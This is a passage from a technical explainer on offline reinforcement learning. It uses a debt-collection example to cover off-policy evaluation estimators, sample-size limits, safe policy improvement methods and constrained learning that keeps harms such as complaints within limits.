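A particular log can be even less informative than this average suggests. The new policy would levy a debtor eight or more times in about 5% of cases, but a million logged cases will probably include none like that. If one does appear, its weight will be at least 120,000, or about 12% of the total. The estimate will therefore usually leave out these cases and occasionally give one far too much influence.

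The per-decision version reduces the problem. A reward cannot depend on actions that come after it, so the analyst multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\beta(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}\right)r_{i,t}$$

The average squared weight is then 2.78 for the first month's reward and 165 for the fifth, and reaches 27,350 only for the last. This helps if money comes in every month, but not if most of it arrives in a final settlement. The analyst can also combine the per-decision and weighted versions. This combination usually gave the best results among the four variants Voloshin and colleagues tested.

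### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids weights by predicting returns. It works like fitted Q-iteration, but the target uses the average over the new policy's actions instead of the maximum:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,Q_k(s'_i,a')$$

After enough rounds, the analyst averages the Q-values of the new policy's actions over the starting states in the log. For single decisions, no rewards follow the first, so the method reduces to predicting the reward of each action. Researchers call this the direct method.

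The estimates are less noisy because no record has a huge weight. The main source of error is the prediction for actions and states that are rare in the log. In the earlier example, a first call brings in $100 and a second brings in $80. Suppose the fitted function predicts $160 for an untried levy in the second month, when the true value is $40. If the new policy calls or levies with equal probability in the second month, fitted Q evaluation estimates the value of the first call as 100 + 0.9 × 120, or $208, while the true value is $154.

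Importance weighting can't give a good estimate here either. Its per-decision version would give $136, because leaving out the missing levies has the same effect as assuming they bring in nothing.

An analyst can also run the new policy in a simulator learned from the log, but the simulator's errors build up over a long case, as they do in training.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with a prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For single decisions, with a predicted reward *r̂*, the estimate is

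$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a)+w_i\left(r_i-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the model predicts $200 for a levy that brings in $160. The direct method then estimates $150 instead of $130. Each logged levy brings in $40 less than predicted, and these levies make up 10% of the log with a weight of 5, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × −$40 = −$20, which brings the estimate back to $130.

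The name means that either the predictions or the propensities can be wrong, as long as the other is right. The next table shows what each method would estimate from a very large log if the true answer is $130. The wrong propensity for a levy is 5%, and the wrong prediction is $200.

| | Importance weighting | Weighted version | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | $130 | $130 | $130 | $130 |
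| Propensities wrong | $207 | $141 | $130 | $130 |
| Predictions wrong | $130 | $130 | $150 | $130 |
| Both wrong | $207 | $141 | $150 | $110 |

For sequences, the analyst starts at the last decision and works backwards through each case:

$$\hat V_t=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a)+w_t\left(r_t+\gamma\,\hat V_{t+1}-Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here *w*<sub>t</sub> is the ratio for that decision, and the value after the last decision is zero. The ratios still multiply as the calculation moves back to the start. Good Q-values make the corrections smaller, but individual debtors still pay more or less than expected by chance, and the multiplied ratios magnify those differences. Voloshin and colleagues found that in random environments with little data, fitted Q evaluation and similar methods were often more accurate without the correction.

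### Picking the best of many candidates

A department usually evaluates several policies, and the highest estimate tends to be too high, as with the settlement offers in the previous section. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If 100 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $10, the highest estimate would be about $25 too high on average.

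The department can avoid this bias by splitting the log in two. It trains and chooses policies on the first part, then scores the chosen policy once on the second, using importance weighting or a doubly robust estimate. Each time a disappointing score leads the department to try another candidate, some of the bias returns. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also changes the training, so that it balances the policy's expected value against the chance that the second part will show a statistically significant improvement.

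*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that dividing the log is not enough if the final score comes from a predictive model. One of its examples adapts easily to debt collection. Suppose the department demands random amounts up to $1,000. Debtors pay in full up to $950, but above that payments drop steeply, reaching zero at $1,000. A straight line through zero fits nearly all the records well and predicts that a $1,000 demand will bring in about $926. A policy based on this line will therefore demand $1,000 and collect nothing. A second model of the same kind, trained on new records, would produce the same line and confirm the forecast.

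They also simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations in the United States, a task in which agencies try to improve refugees' chances of finding work. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of a job depended on the person and the place but not on the combination, so no way of matching people to places could beat random assignment. When evaluated with predictive models, matching nevertheless appeared to produce gains of around 60%. Earlier studies had used the same kind of evaluation on real refugee data and reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those real gains were zero, and according to Bastani and colleagues, one of the original teams has since established gains with a method that does not rely on a predictive model.

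Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported the benefit of a policy learned from data, 53 measured that benefit with a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the policy. The most common justification was the model's high accuracy on past records. But optimizing a policy against an accurate model can lead it to the few places where the model is wrong. Fitted Q evaluation carries the same risk when it scores a policy that was trained on similar Q-values.

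### How well estimates match results for single decisions

Adyen's system adjusts payment requests to make banks more likely to approve them. Egg compared offline estimates with the results of many A/B tests over a year. Estimates from importance weighting and its weighted version had a correlation above 0.8 with the live results every week. The correlation was negative for the direct method and close to zero for doubly robust estimation.

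The noise in the weighting methods mostly disappeared after about a million transactions. The poor result for doubly robust estimation is harder to explain. Egg attributes it to the weak reward model, but with correct propensities a weak model should only add noise, and Adyen had enough data to average out a lot of noise. The propensities, or how Adyen applied the method, may also have been a problem.

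A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the live results, but any one estimate may still be too inaccurate to justify a release. Adyen uses the estimates to decide which policies to A/B test. This seems sensible, as 58% of its earlier A/B tests were inconclusive. A test can still catch a bad policy that scored too well offline, but a good policy that scored badly may never be tested.

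In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) use old A/B tests to choose policies that keep learning after launch. They generated artificial tests with 3,000 cases each, ranked policies with doubly robust estimates, and then ran the same policies in a simulator. The adaptive policies did better than a fixed split when different people responded to different actions, but brought little benefit when everyone responded alike.

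The differences in these artificial tests were large. In one, an action succeeded 80% of the time for one group and 10% for another, while the alternative did the reverse. A method that finds such effects may still miss the smaller ones that businesses usually look for. The simulator used the same success rates as the artificial test, so customers never changed their behaviour, and Alves and colleagues describe the simulation as a best case. They also applied the ranking to three public datasets, but without a live test. Offline evaluation scores a frozen version of each policy, whereas an adaptive policy changes with every result.

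The weights can also shorten the live test. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that when two policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise but no information about which policy is better. Suppose the department tests the clerks' 10% policy against the new 50% policy on equal groups. The usual analysis gives every outcome a weight of 2 or −2, depending on the group. Jeunen's method subtracts the clerks' probability of taking the action from the new policy's, then divides by the action's overall probability in the test. In both groups, each levy then has a weight of 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, and each call −0.4/0.7, or −0.57.

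The average squared weight falls from 4 to 0.76. The method first subtracts a baseline from the results. If the results of calls and levies vary by similar amounts around that same baseline, the test needs roughly a fifth as many cases. Jeunen proves that the method never adds noise if the baseline is chosen well, and demonstrates the savings in simulations.

### How well estimates match results for sequences

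Voloshin and colleagues built the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS) and used it to compare 33 methods under controlled conditions in eight simulated environments, from small puzzles with a few steps to an Atari racing game with 1,000. No method was consistently best. The most successful combined fitted Q evaluation with a variant of doubly robust estimation, and came within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 24%, and was the best prediction method when data was scarce. In the racing game, no prediction method was convincingly better than assuming the new policy would perform like the old one.

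A large difference between the old and new policies can make estimates less accurate than long sequences do. In one comparison, longer sequences made estimates ten times less accurate and a bigger difference between the policies made them a hundred times less accurate, although both changes raised the largest possible weight by the same amount. A department can expect better estimates for a small change to its current policy than for a radical one, even if its cases last for many months.

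Fu and colleagues released the DOPE benchmark, which measures how well methods choose between policies. Each task has 10 to 96 candidate policies, and they ran each candidate at least 1,000 times in a simulator to find its true value. They then compared the true ranking with each method's estimated ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

The rank correlation was 0.69 in one group of tasks, where the logs came from agents that had explored widely and the candidate policies had trained on those same logs. It was only 0.25 in the other group, where many logs were narrower and the candidates had trained separately. A company's log is more likely to resemble those in the second group.

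The methods also failed in different ways. On some tasks, fitted Q evaluation greatly overestimated the performance of poor policies, which is dangerous if an organisation relies on it to reject them. Learned simulators sometimes gave all candidates similar scores. In the harder group, one version of fitted Q evaluation had the smallest errors and picked the best candidates, but importance weighting and doubly robust estimation ranked candidates better overall. The right method therefore depends partly on whether the department needs to forecast a policy's performance, rank the candidates or choose one.

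There is also some evidence from live tests of sequential decisions. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares offline scores with the results of four A/B tests of advertising incentives. Fitted Q evaluation correctly predicted the direction of the difference in all four. This is encouraging, but random guessing would get all four right one time in 16, and the paper doesn't claim that the magnitudes of the estimates are unbiased.

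A pricing simulation by Rawat shows how even a fully randomised log can fail. A firm offers discounts of up to 25% to 40 customers in turn. Customers compare each offer with the average of earlier discounts, so generous discounts now reduce later sales. The task was to rank six policies from logs of 500 sequences. These are the average rank correlations over ten repetitions:

| Source of the log | Fitted Q evaluation | Per-decision weighting | Doubly robust |
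|---|---|---|---|
| A random discount for every customer | −0.04 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| The current pricing rule, with some random choices | −0.33 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| Seven past pricing rules, each with some random choices | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

The best policy was to offer no discounts. Policies chosen using fitted Q evaluation on the random log were on average 0.21 reward units worse than the best policy, and the best and worst candidates differed by only 0.34. With the log from seven rules, the shortfall fell to 0.04.

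The random log contained plenty of sales at every discount, but few to customers used to very small discounts. Random discounts average about 12.5%, so the customers in the log were nearly always used to moderate ones. Under the no-discount policy, customers come to expect very little discount. In three-quarters of that policy's decisions, the average of earlier discounts was lower than in 99% of the random log. Fitted Q evaluation had to extrapolate to such customers, and it undervalued the policy. Importance weighting failed for the same reason as in the ten-decision example. For most candidates, the 500 random sequences provided only as much information as about two sequences would. The log from seven past rules contained long runs of both low and high discounts, which gave fitted Q evaluation the data it needed.

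A collections department could repeat this mistake by tossing a coin every month to choose between a call and a levy for each debtor. Only about one debtor in 4,000 would go a whole year without a levy, so the log would contain very little evidence about a policy of calls alone. The department would learn more about long-term effects by assigning groups of debtors to different policies and keeping each group on its policy for the full year.

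## What can be guaranteed before a policy goes live?

An estimate from a log can be wrong, so a department may want a guarantee before it releases a new policy. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the policy collects at least as much per case as the clerks do. Researchers have proved several such guarantees, but all of them require data about what the new policy would do. They can require far more of this data than any organisation's log contains.

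### How many records does a $5 gain take?

Suppose a new policy collects $5 more per case than the clerks, whose average the department knows precisely. The amount collected varies from case to case with a standard deviation of $100. If the department tries the policy on *n* debtors, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.645 × 100/√*n* dollars below the measured average. To show a $5 gain, this margin can be at most $5:

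$$n\ge\left(\frac{1.645\times 100}{5}\right)^2\approx 1{,}080$$

With 1,080 trials, the policy has only an even chance of passing, because the measured gain will be below $5 half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,470 trials.

A log is much less efficient for long cases. In the earlier example with ten monthly decisions, the clerks levied 10% of the time and the new policy levied half the time. If weighting inflates the variance 27,350 times, the department needs about 30 million logged sequences. At 10,000 new cases a month, collecting them would take almost 250 years.

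The inflation depends on how much the new policy differs from the old one:

| Share of levies under the new policy | Inflation of the variance over ten decisions | Logged sequences needed to show a $5 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3 | 1,420 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 3,100 |
| 30% | 40 | 43,000 |
| 50% | 27,350 | 30 million |

A smaller change usually brings a smaller gain, and confirming a gain half as large takes four times as much data. If the gain is proportional to the change in levies, the 20% policy's gain is the easiest of the four to confirm.

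These figures also assume that the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any distribution within a known range. If every debtor pays between $0 and $1,000, this bound requires about 60,000 direct trials instead of 1,080.

### Coverage as a ratio

Weighting treats two debtors differently if they have different histories, even if they are now in the same state. Most theory avoids this by comparing how often the policy and the log visit each state and action. If ρ<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the policy's state-action frequency and *p*<sub>D</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the share of log records with that state and action, the coverage ratio is

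$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{p_D(s,a)}$$

A lower ratio means better coverage. If the ratio is 5, every action the policy takes in a given state appears in the log at least a fifth as often as the policy takes it there. If the policy ever takes an action that the log doesn't contain for that state, the ratio is infinite.

In the ten-month example, suppose that levies don't affect a debtor's later states. The ratio is then 5 however many months a case lasts, although the weight of a whole sequence can reach 5<sup>10</sup>, or almost 10 million. A method that uses states well might therefore need far fewer than 30 million sequences.

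A stricter measure, called concentrability, takes the largest ratio over all possible policies. It would be 10 here, because one possible policy levies everyone. Keeping this measure small is difficult, since the log must cover bad policies as well as good ones.

### What pessimism guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a guarantee that depends only on how well the log covers one good policy. The algorithm works backwards from the last of *H* steps. At each step it estimates the value of every action and subtracts a penalty, Γ, that is at least as large as the possible error in that estimate. It then chooses the action with the highest remaining value.

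If the penalties are large enough everywhere, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by at most

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The shortfall is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take. The factor of 2 arises because an estimate may already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. The same argument works for any other comparison policy, including the clerks'.

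An example with a single decision shows why other actions don't matter. Suppose the department sets the penalty at two standard errors and every estimate is within that distance of the truth:

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Penalty | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 900 | $100 | $7 | $93 |
| Levy | 100 | $160 | $20 | $140 |
| Payment plan | 4 | $180 | $100 | $80 |

An agent without a penalty picks the payment plan, which may have done well in four cases by luck. The pessimistic agent picks the levy. If the levy is the best action, the guarantee limits the loss to $40. With four times as many levies in the log, the limit would be $20. More records of payment plans would not change the guarantee.

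Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of *d* features. If the log covers the best policy well enough, the shortfall is at most proportional to *d*<sup>3/2</sup>*H*<sup>2</sup>/√*K*, apart from a logarithmic factor, where *K* is the number of logged sequences. With 10 features and 12 monthly decisions, the department would need about 21 million sequences to bring this expression down to 1, when the highest possible return is 12. The theorem describes how the shortfall shrinks as the log grows but does not give a practical sample size.

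The guarantee also requires the penalty to be at least as large as the actual error. The CQL penalty described earlier depends on an action's share of the log, not on the number of records, so calling an algorithm pessimistic doesn't mean this theorem applies to it.

### Why good coverage may not be enough

In ordinary prediction, a reasonable amount of data is usually enough if the chosen type of function can represent the right answer and the data covers the relevant cases. Estimating Q-values can take far more data under similar conditions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that the number of records needed to evaluate a policy can grow as (*d*/2)<sup>*H*</sup>, even if every policy's Q-values are linear in *d* features and the log covers all the features equally.

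The construction is easiest to follow with 8 features and 10 steps. Each step has four ordinary states and one special state. The log covers the ordinary states evenly but contains no special states. Given the special state's features, any linear function assigns it half the sum of the four ordinary states' values. Those four values are equal, so the special state is worth twice as much as each ordinary state.

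An action in each ordinary state leads to the special state at the next step, so the doubling repeats at every step back from the end. If an ordinary state at the last step is worth *r*, the special state at the start is worth 2<sup>10</sup>*r*, or 1,024*r*. A policy that starts there is worth 0 if *r* is 0, and 1 if *r* is 1/1,024.

In both cases, all logged rewards before the last step are 0. Rewards at the last step are +1 or −1 with almost equal probability, and their average is *r*. Distinguishing an average of 1/1,024 from zero takes on the order of 1,024<sup>2</sup> records, or about a million. With 20 steps, it takes about a trillion. Every small error at the end doubles at each step, just as an agent's extrapolation errors can grow when it learns from its own estimates.

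*Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that a finite coverage ratio isn't enough either. This answers the objection that the log covers the features but not the special states, which makes the ratio infinite. The paper's example has a concentrability of at most 16, two actions and only two candidate Q-functions, one of which is always correct.

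The agent has one real choice. Option A has a known value of 3/8. Option B leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there to a win worth 1 with some probability. The log covers all the intermediate states evenly, but option B can reach only some of them. The others are decoys that can lead to a different outcome, Z, whose reward does not appear in the log. The agent could be in either of two worlds:

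| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate states that option B can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a win from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Wins among logged outcomes | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Z among logged outcomes | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better choice | A | B |

The logged outcomes have the same proportions in both worlds, but the better choice differs. The log also contains some records of option B that show which state it led to. These help only if the same state appears in another record, which rarely happens when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. If a debtor's file has 30 fields with ten possible values each, there are 10<sup>30</sup> states, whose cube root is ten billion.

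The decoys make the problem hard. If the log contained only states that option B can reach, the agent could just count the wins. Collecting data on more kinds of cases can therefore make learning harder if the analyst can't tell which ones matter. A real log cannot contain unreachable states, because it comes from policies that people ran, but Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for such logs. The amount of data required there grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability or the length of the problem.

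Both results describe worst cases. Real debtors with similar files tend to behave similarly, which an analyst can use, whereas a decoy has no feature that identifies it. The results show that good coverage and a suitable type of function cannot guarantee success without a further assumption, but learning from a particular log may still succeed.

One such assumption is completeness, which requires the set of candidate functions to represent every target that fitted Q-iteration could produce, not just the final answer. If completeness holds and concentrability is low, the amount of data required no longer depends on the number of states. However, Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single function to the set can violate completeness, so a larger neural network doesn't necessarily satisfy the assumption.

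### Release only if the lower bound is high enough

An organisation can also test one finished policy instead of trying to guarantee that its training will succeed. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's return from data that other policies produced. The same researchers turn such bounds into a release rule in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). A department could apply it as follows:

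1. It chooses a minimum return, such as the clerks' average, and an acceptable chance of error, δ, such as 5%.
2. It splits the log in two and uses one part to find a promising policy.
3. It uses the other part to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's return.
4. It releases the policy if the bound is above the minimum. Otherwise, the clerks carry on as before.

Suppose the second part contains 1,000 single decisions by clerks who levied 10% of debtors and collected $106 per case. The estimate for a policy that levies half of debtors is $130. As calculated earlier, these records give about as much information as 360 live trials, so the standard error is about $5.30. The lower bound is therefore about $121, and the policy passes. With ten decisions per case, even a million sequences give only as much information as about 37 live trials. The lower bound would then be about $27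 below the estimate, so many good policies would fail.

The 5% chance of error applies to one release. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound for repeated releases from 2δ to *k*δ, where *k* is the number of rounds. A department that updates its policy every month at δ = 5% can therefore guarantee only that its chance of releasing at least one bad policy in a year is at most 60%. To keep the yearly bound at 5%, it could set δ to about 0.42% each month. Showing the $5 gain would then take about 2,800 direct trials instead of 1,080.

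### Copy the baseline where data is thin

A release test accepts or rejects a whole policy. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead let the agent change only the decisions for which it has enough evidence. Their method, SPIBB, has three steps:

1. The department sets a minimum number of records, *N*.
2. For every action with fewer than *N* records in a state, the agent copies the probability that the baseline policy gives it.
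3. The agent gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

With *N* at 50, the method would change the clerks' policy in one state like this:

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Clerks | SPIBB | Variant without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 700 | $100 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Levy | 280 | $160 | 28% | 98% | 99% |
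| Court case | 10 | $300 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Discount | 10 | $40 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

An ordinary agent would take every debtor to court based on an estimate from ten cases. SPIBB does not rely on that estimate, but it also keeps offering discounts that seem to bring in little. The variant in the last column can take rare actions less often but never more often. It did better than SPIBB in most of Laroche and colleagues' tests, but it has no safety guarantee.

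For the original method, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\left[\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\right]$$

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible return, and the bracket contains the improvement predicted by a model built from the log. Unlike the importance weights, this bound does not grow exponentially with the length of a case. But it applies only when the number of states is finite, and it can be extremely loose.

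One of their tests used a grid with 25 states and four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. With *N* at 20 and δ at 5%, the first term of ζ is 128, so the theorem's bound on the loss is far larger than any loss that could occur. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records for each action in each state.

The experimental results are much more encouraging than the bound. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test 100,000 times, and SPIBB's average over the worst 1% of runs was nearly always above the baseline. An ordinary agent sometimes learned a terrible policy even from a large log, because the baseline had taken some actions only once or twice. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 records, a neural-network version of SPIBB improved on the baseline on average and in the worst 10% of runs once *N* was at least 8. In other tests,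 SPIBB was too cautious when the log was small and the baseline was poor.

SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities, which clerks rarely record. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for a baseline that the analyst estimates from the log. These bounds also assume a finite number of states. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict cutoff with a limit that depends on how uncertain each estimate is. It reports better safety and average results than SPIBB with *N* set to 10.

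### Return no policy if the limits fail

A guarantee about money does not protect against other harms. The policy that levies half of all debtors passed the release test above, but its complaint rate is 5%, well over the department's limit of 3%. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues presented in 2019, let the user define several kinds of unwanted behaviour and an acceptable chance of error for each. A typical design works as follows:

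1. The user writes each requirement as a measurable limit, such as a complaint rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence.
2. The algorithm splits the data and uses one part to search for a policy that performs well and is likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate a confidence bound for every limit.
4. It returns the policy if all the bounds are within their limits. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

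The last answer may mean that no policy can meet the limits, that the log is too small, or that the algorithm picked a poor candidate. The organisation then needs a fallback, such as its existing policy, which may itself break the limits.

The test also changes which policy is best to propose. Levying 25% of debtors gives an expected complaint rate of exactly 3%, so the upper bound would exceed the limit about 95% of the time. The algorithm has to propose fewer levies to leave a margin, which shrinks as the log grows. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) combines this approach with SPIBB for problems with a finite number of states.

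### Assumptions behind the guarantees

A 95% confidence level accounts for chance in the data. It doesn't include the possibility that one of the following assumptions is wrong:

- **The log describes the conditions after launch.** Jin and colleagues allow the clerks to have changed how they chose actions, even in response to earlier results. But debtors must respond to each action in the same way throughout the log and after launch. A recession could break this assumption.
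- **The records support a causal comparison.** Rawat lists two requirements. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the result of the action actually taken, so a levy that the bank never carried out must not count as a levy. Sequential exchangeability means that, among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action was unrelated to how the case would have turned out under each action. An unrecorded confounder violates it.
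- **The action probabilities are correct.** Importance weighting and SPIBB both depend on them.
- **The cases are sufficiently independent.** If 1,000 debtors work for the same employer and it closes, their missed payments provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated cases would.
- **The mathematical conditions hold.** A confidence bound may need a known range of outcomes or an average that follows a bell curve. A pessimistic algorithm needs penalties that cover its errors, and if it uses a neural network, it is difficult to verify that they do.
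- **The department counts every test.** If it tries several policies on the same data and releases one that passes, its chance of error can exceed δ.

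## Can past data teach an agent to stay within a limit?

A collections department that trains an agent on its log can set a limit on complaints as well as a reward. The agent must then estimate from the same records how much money each action brings in and how many complaints it causes. Several recent methods kept average harm within the limit on every simulated task their developers tested, but they all need a log with enough records of harm.

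### Why cost is harder to learn than return

Suppose the log contains only 20 levies on a certain kind of debtor. If each has a 9% chance of leading to a complaint, the chance that none does is 0.91<sup>20</sup>, or about 15%. In that case, the complaint rate estimated from the log would be zero.

An agent that searches for permitted actions tends to find these gaps. Suppose the department has 100 equally common kinds of debtor, with 20 logged levies on each, and knows that calls lead to complaints in 1% of cases. The true complaint rate for levies is 9% for every kind, but about 15 kinds will have no recorded complaints from levies, 30 will have one and 28 will have two. To collect as much as possible within the 3% limit, the agent levies the kinds with the lowest recorded rates and calls the rest. It estimates that it can levy about 56 of the 100 kinds, but because of the winner's curse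 again, the real overall complaint rate would be about 5.5%.

The error can also spread from later steps to earlier ones, as it does with estimates of returns. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, point out that an agent underestimates future harm if it takes the lowest estimate over all actions, including those missing from the log. Being pessimistic about harm therefore means raising the estimated harm of unfamiliar actions.

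Estimated complaint rates also have to be right in absolute terms. An agent that overestimates every return by $20 still picks the best action. But if it underestimates every complaint rate by half, it will levy 62.5% of debtors and cause complaints in 6% of cases. An agent that learns online would observe the extra complaints and raise its multiplier. An offline agent adjusts its multiplier using only its own estimate, so if that estimate is too low, the multiplier falls.

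Careful operators leave few records of harm, which makes it harder for an agent to learn from their data how to stay within a limit. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) note in *V-OCBF* that existing offline methods often struggle when unsafe events are rare or missing in the data.

### Four ways to build a limit into offline learning

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced in 2022, learns separate Q-values for reward and cost. It raises the estimated cost of actions that differ from those in the log, so an untried levy looks expensive. When it updates the reward values, it ignores future rewards from actions whose estimated cost is above the limit:

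$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le d\}\;Q(s',a')\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a first call brings in $100 and a second call would bring in $80 next month, but the agent's current policy would choose an untried levy over the second call. CPQ assigns that levy a value of zero, so it values the first call at $100, although the call is really worth $172 after discounting. An immediate levy valued at $160 then looks better than the call. Later updates may correct this, but Tayal and colleagues warn that CPQ's large penalties can distort the values it learns.

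COptiDICE, which Lee, Paduraru and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns a weight for each state and action. The weight is the ratio of their frequency under the policy to their frequency in the log, the same ratio that measures coverage. COptiDICE chooses the weights to maximise return within the cost limit, without moving too far from the log, and then imitates the weighted records. If clerks levied 10% of debtors, the best policy under the 3% limit gives each levy a weight of 2.5 and each call a weight of 0.83, which raises the share of levies to 25%. The weights are hard to estimate. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute COptiDICE's poor results in their tests to inaccurate weights.

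The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), from Liu, Guo and colleagues in 2023, extends Decision Transformer. An engineer gives CDT a target return and a cost budget, and it predicts the actions that went with similar totals in the log. As with returns, some logged cases may have met the budget by luck. If the department asks for $160 and no complaints, 91% of the logged levies match that request. The agent will therefore levy everyone, and 9% will complain.

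Setting a smaller budget may not keep the agent within the limit. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested CDT on eight tasks in which a simulated robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. CDT exceeded the cost limit on all eight, even when they set its target to a fifth of that limit. Changing the target barely changed the actual cost.

FISOR, which Zheng, Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, first separates states from which the agent can still avoid all future harm from states where it is already too late. A server room at 26.8°C is within a 27°C limit, but if it will warm by 0.4°C even at full cooling, the agent can't keep it there. FISOR maximises return in the first kind of state, called feasible, and minimises future harm in the second. Keswani and colleagues describe how it identifies them:

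$$V_h(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}h(s_t),\qquad h(s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if there is no harm}\\ 25 & \text{if there is harm}\end{cases}$$

A state is feasible if *V*<sub>h</sub> is zero or less. The agent estimates *V*<sub>h</sub> from logged actions only, using a version of IQL's weighting modified to favour the least harmful of them.

Like other limits that apply at every step, this limit suits predictable harms better than complaints. Read strictly, it would rule out even calls, but the learned value is an average over outcomes. For a single decision with a probability *p* of harm, that value is roughly 26*p* − 1, which is negative for a call and positive for a levy. Using the number 25 therefore implicitly limits the risk of harm to about 3.8%, a threshold nobody in the department chose.

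FOCAL, a method from Keswani and colleagues, keeps this separation but improves the policy differently. It adjusts actions directly to raise the estimated return in feasible states and lower the estimated harm in others. It also chooses from a narrower range of actions when a violation seems close. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limit on every task they tested.

### Budgets that change with each decision

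*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends the idea of feasible states to limits on total cost. Its method, BCRL, ignores reward at first and learns *Q*<sub>c</sub>\*(*s*, *a*), the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action. The agent also tracks a budget, δ, and may take an action if its lowest achievable cost is within that budget.

Suppose each debtor's case lasts 12 months, a call causes 0.01 complaints on average and a levy causes 0.09. A limit of 3% per month gives a budget of 0.36 for the whole case. Without discounting, an agent that levies as early as possible has these choices:

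| Month | Budget | Lowest achievable cost after a levy | Levy permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | No |

It can then only make calls for the remaining nine months, and the expected total is exactly 0.36.

The obvious way to update the budget is to subtract the cost so far. But a case can take a bad turn by chance, and the remaining budget may then be too small for even the most careful policy. BCRL avoids this with a different update:

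$$\delta'=V_c^{*}(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_c^{*}(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

*V*<sub>c</sub>\* is the lowest achievable cost from the new state. The agent is always allowed at least this much cost, plus whatever allowance it had left over. Taking an avoidable risk uses up some of its allowance, whether or not the risk leads to harm.

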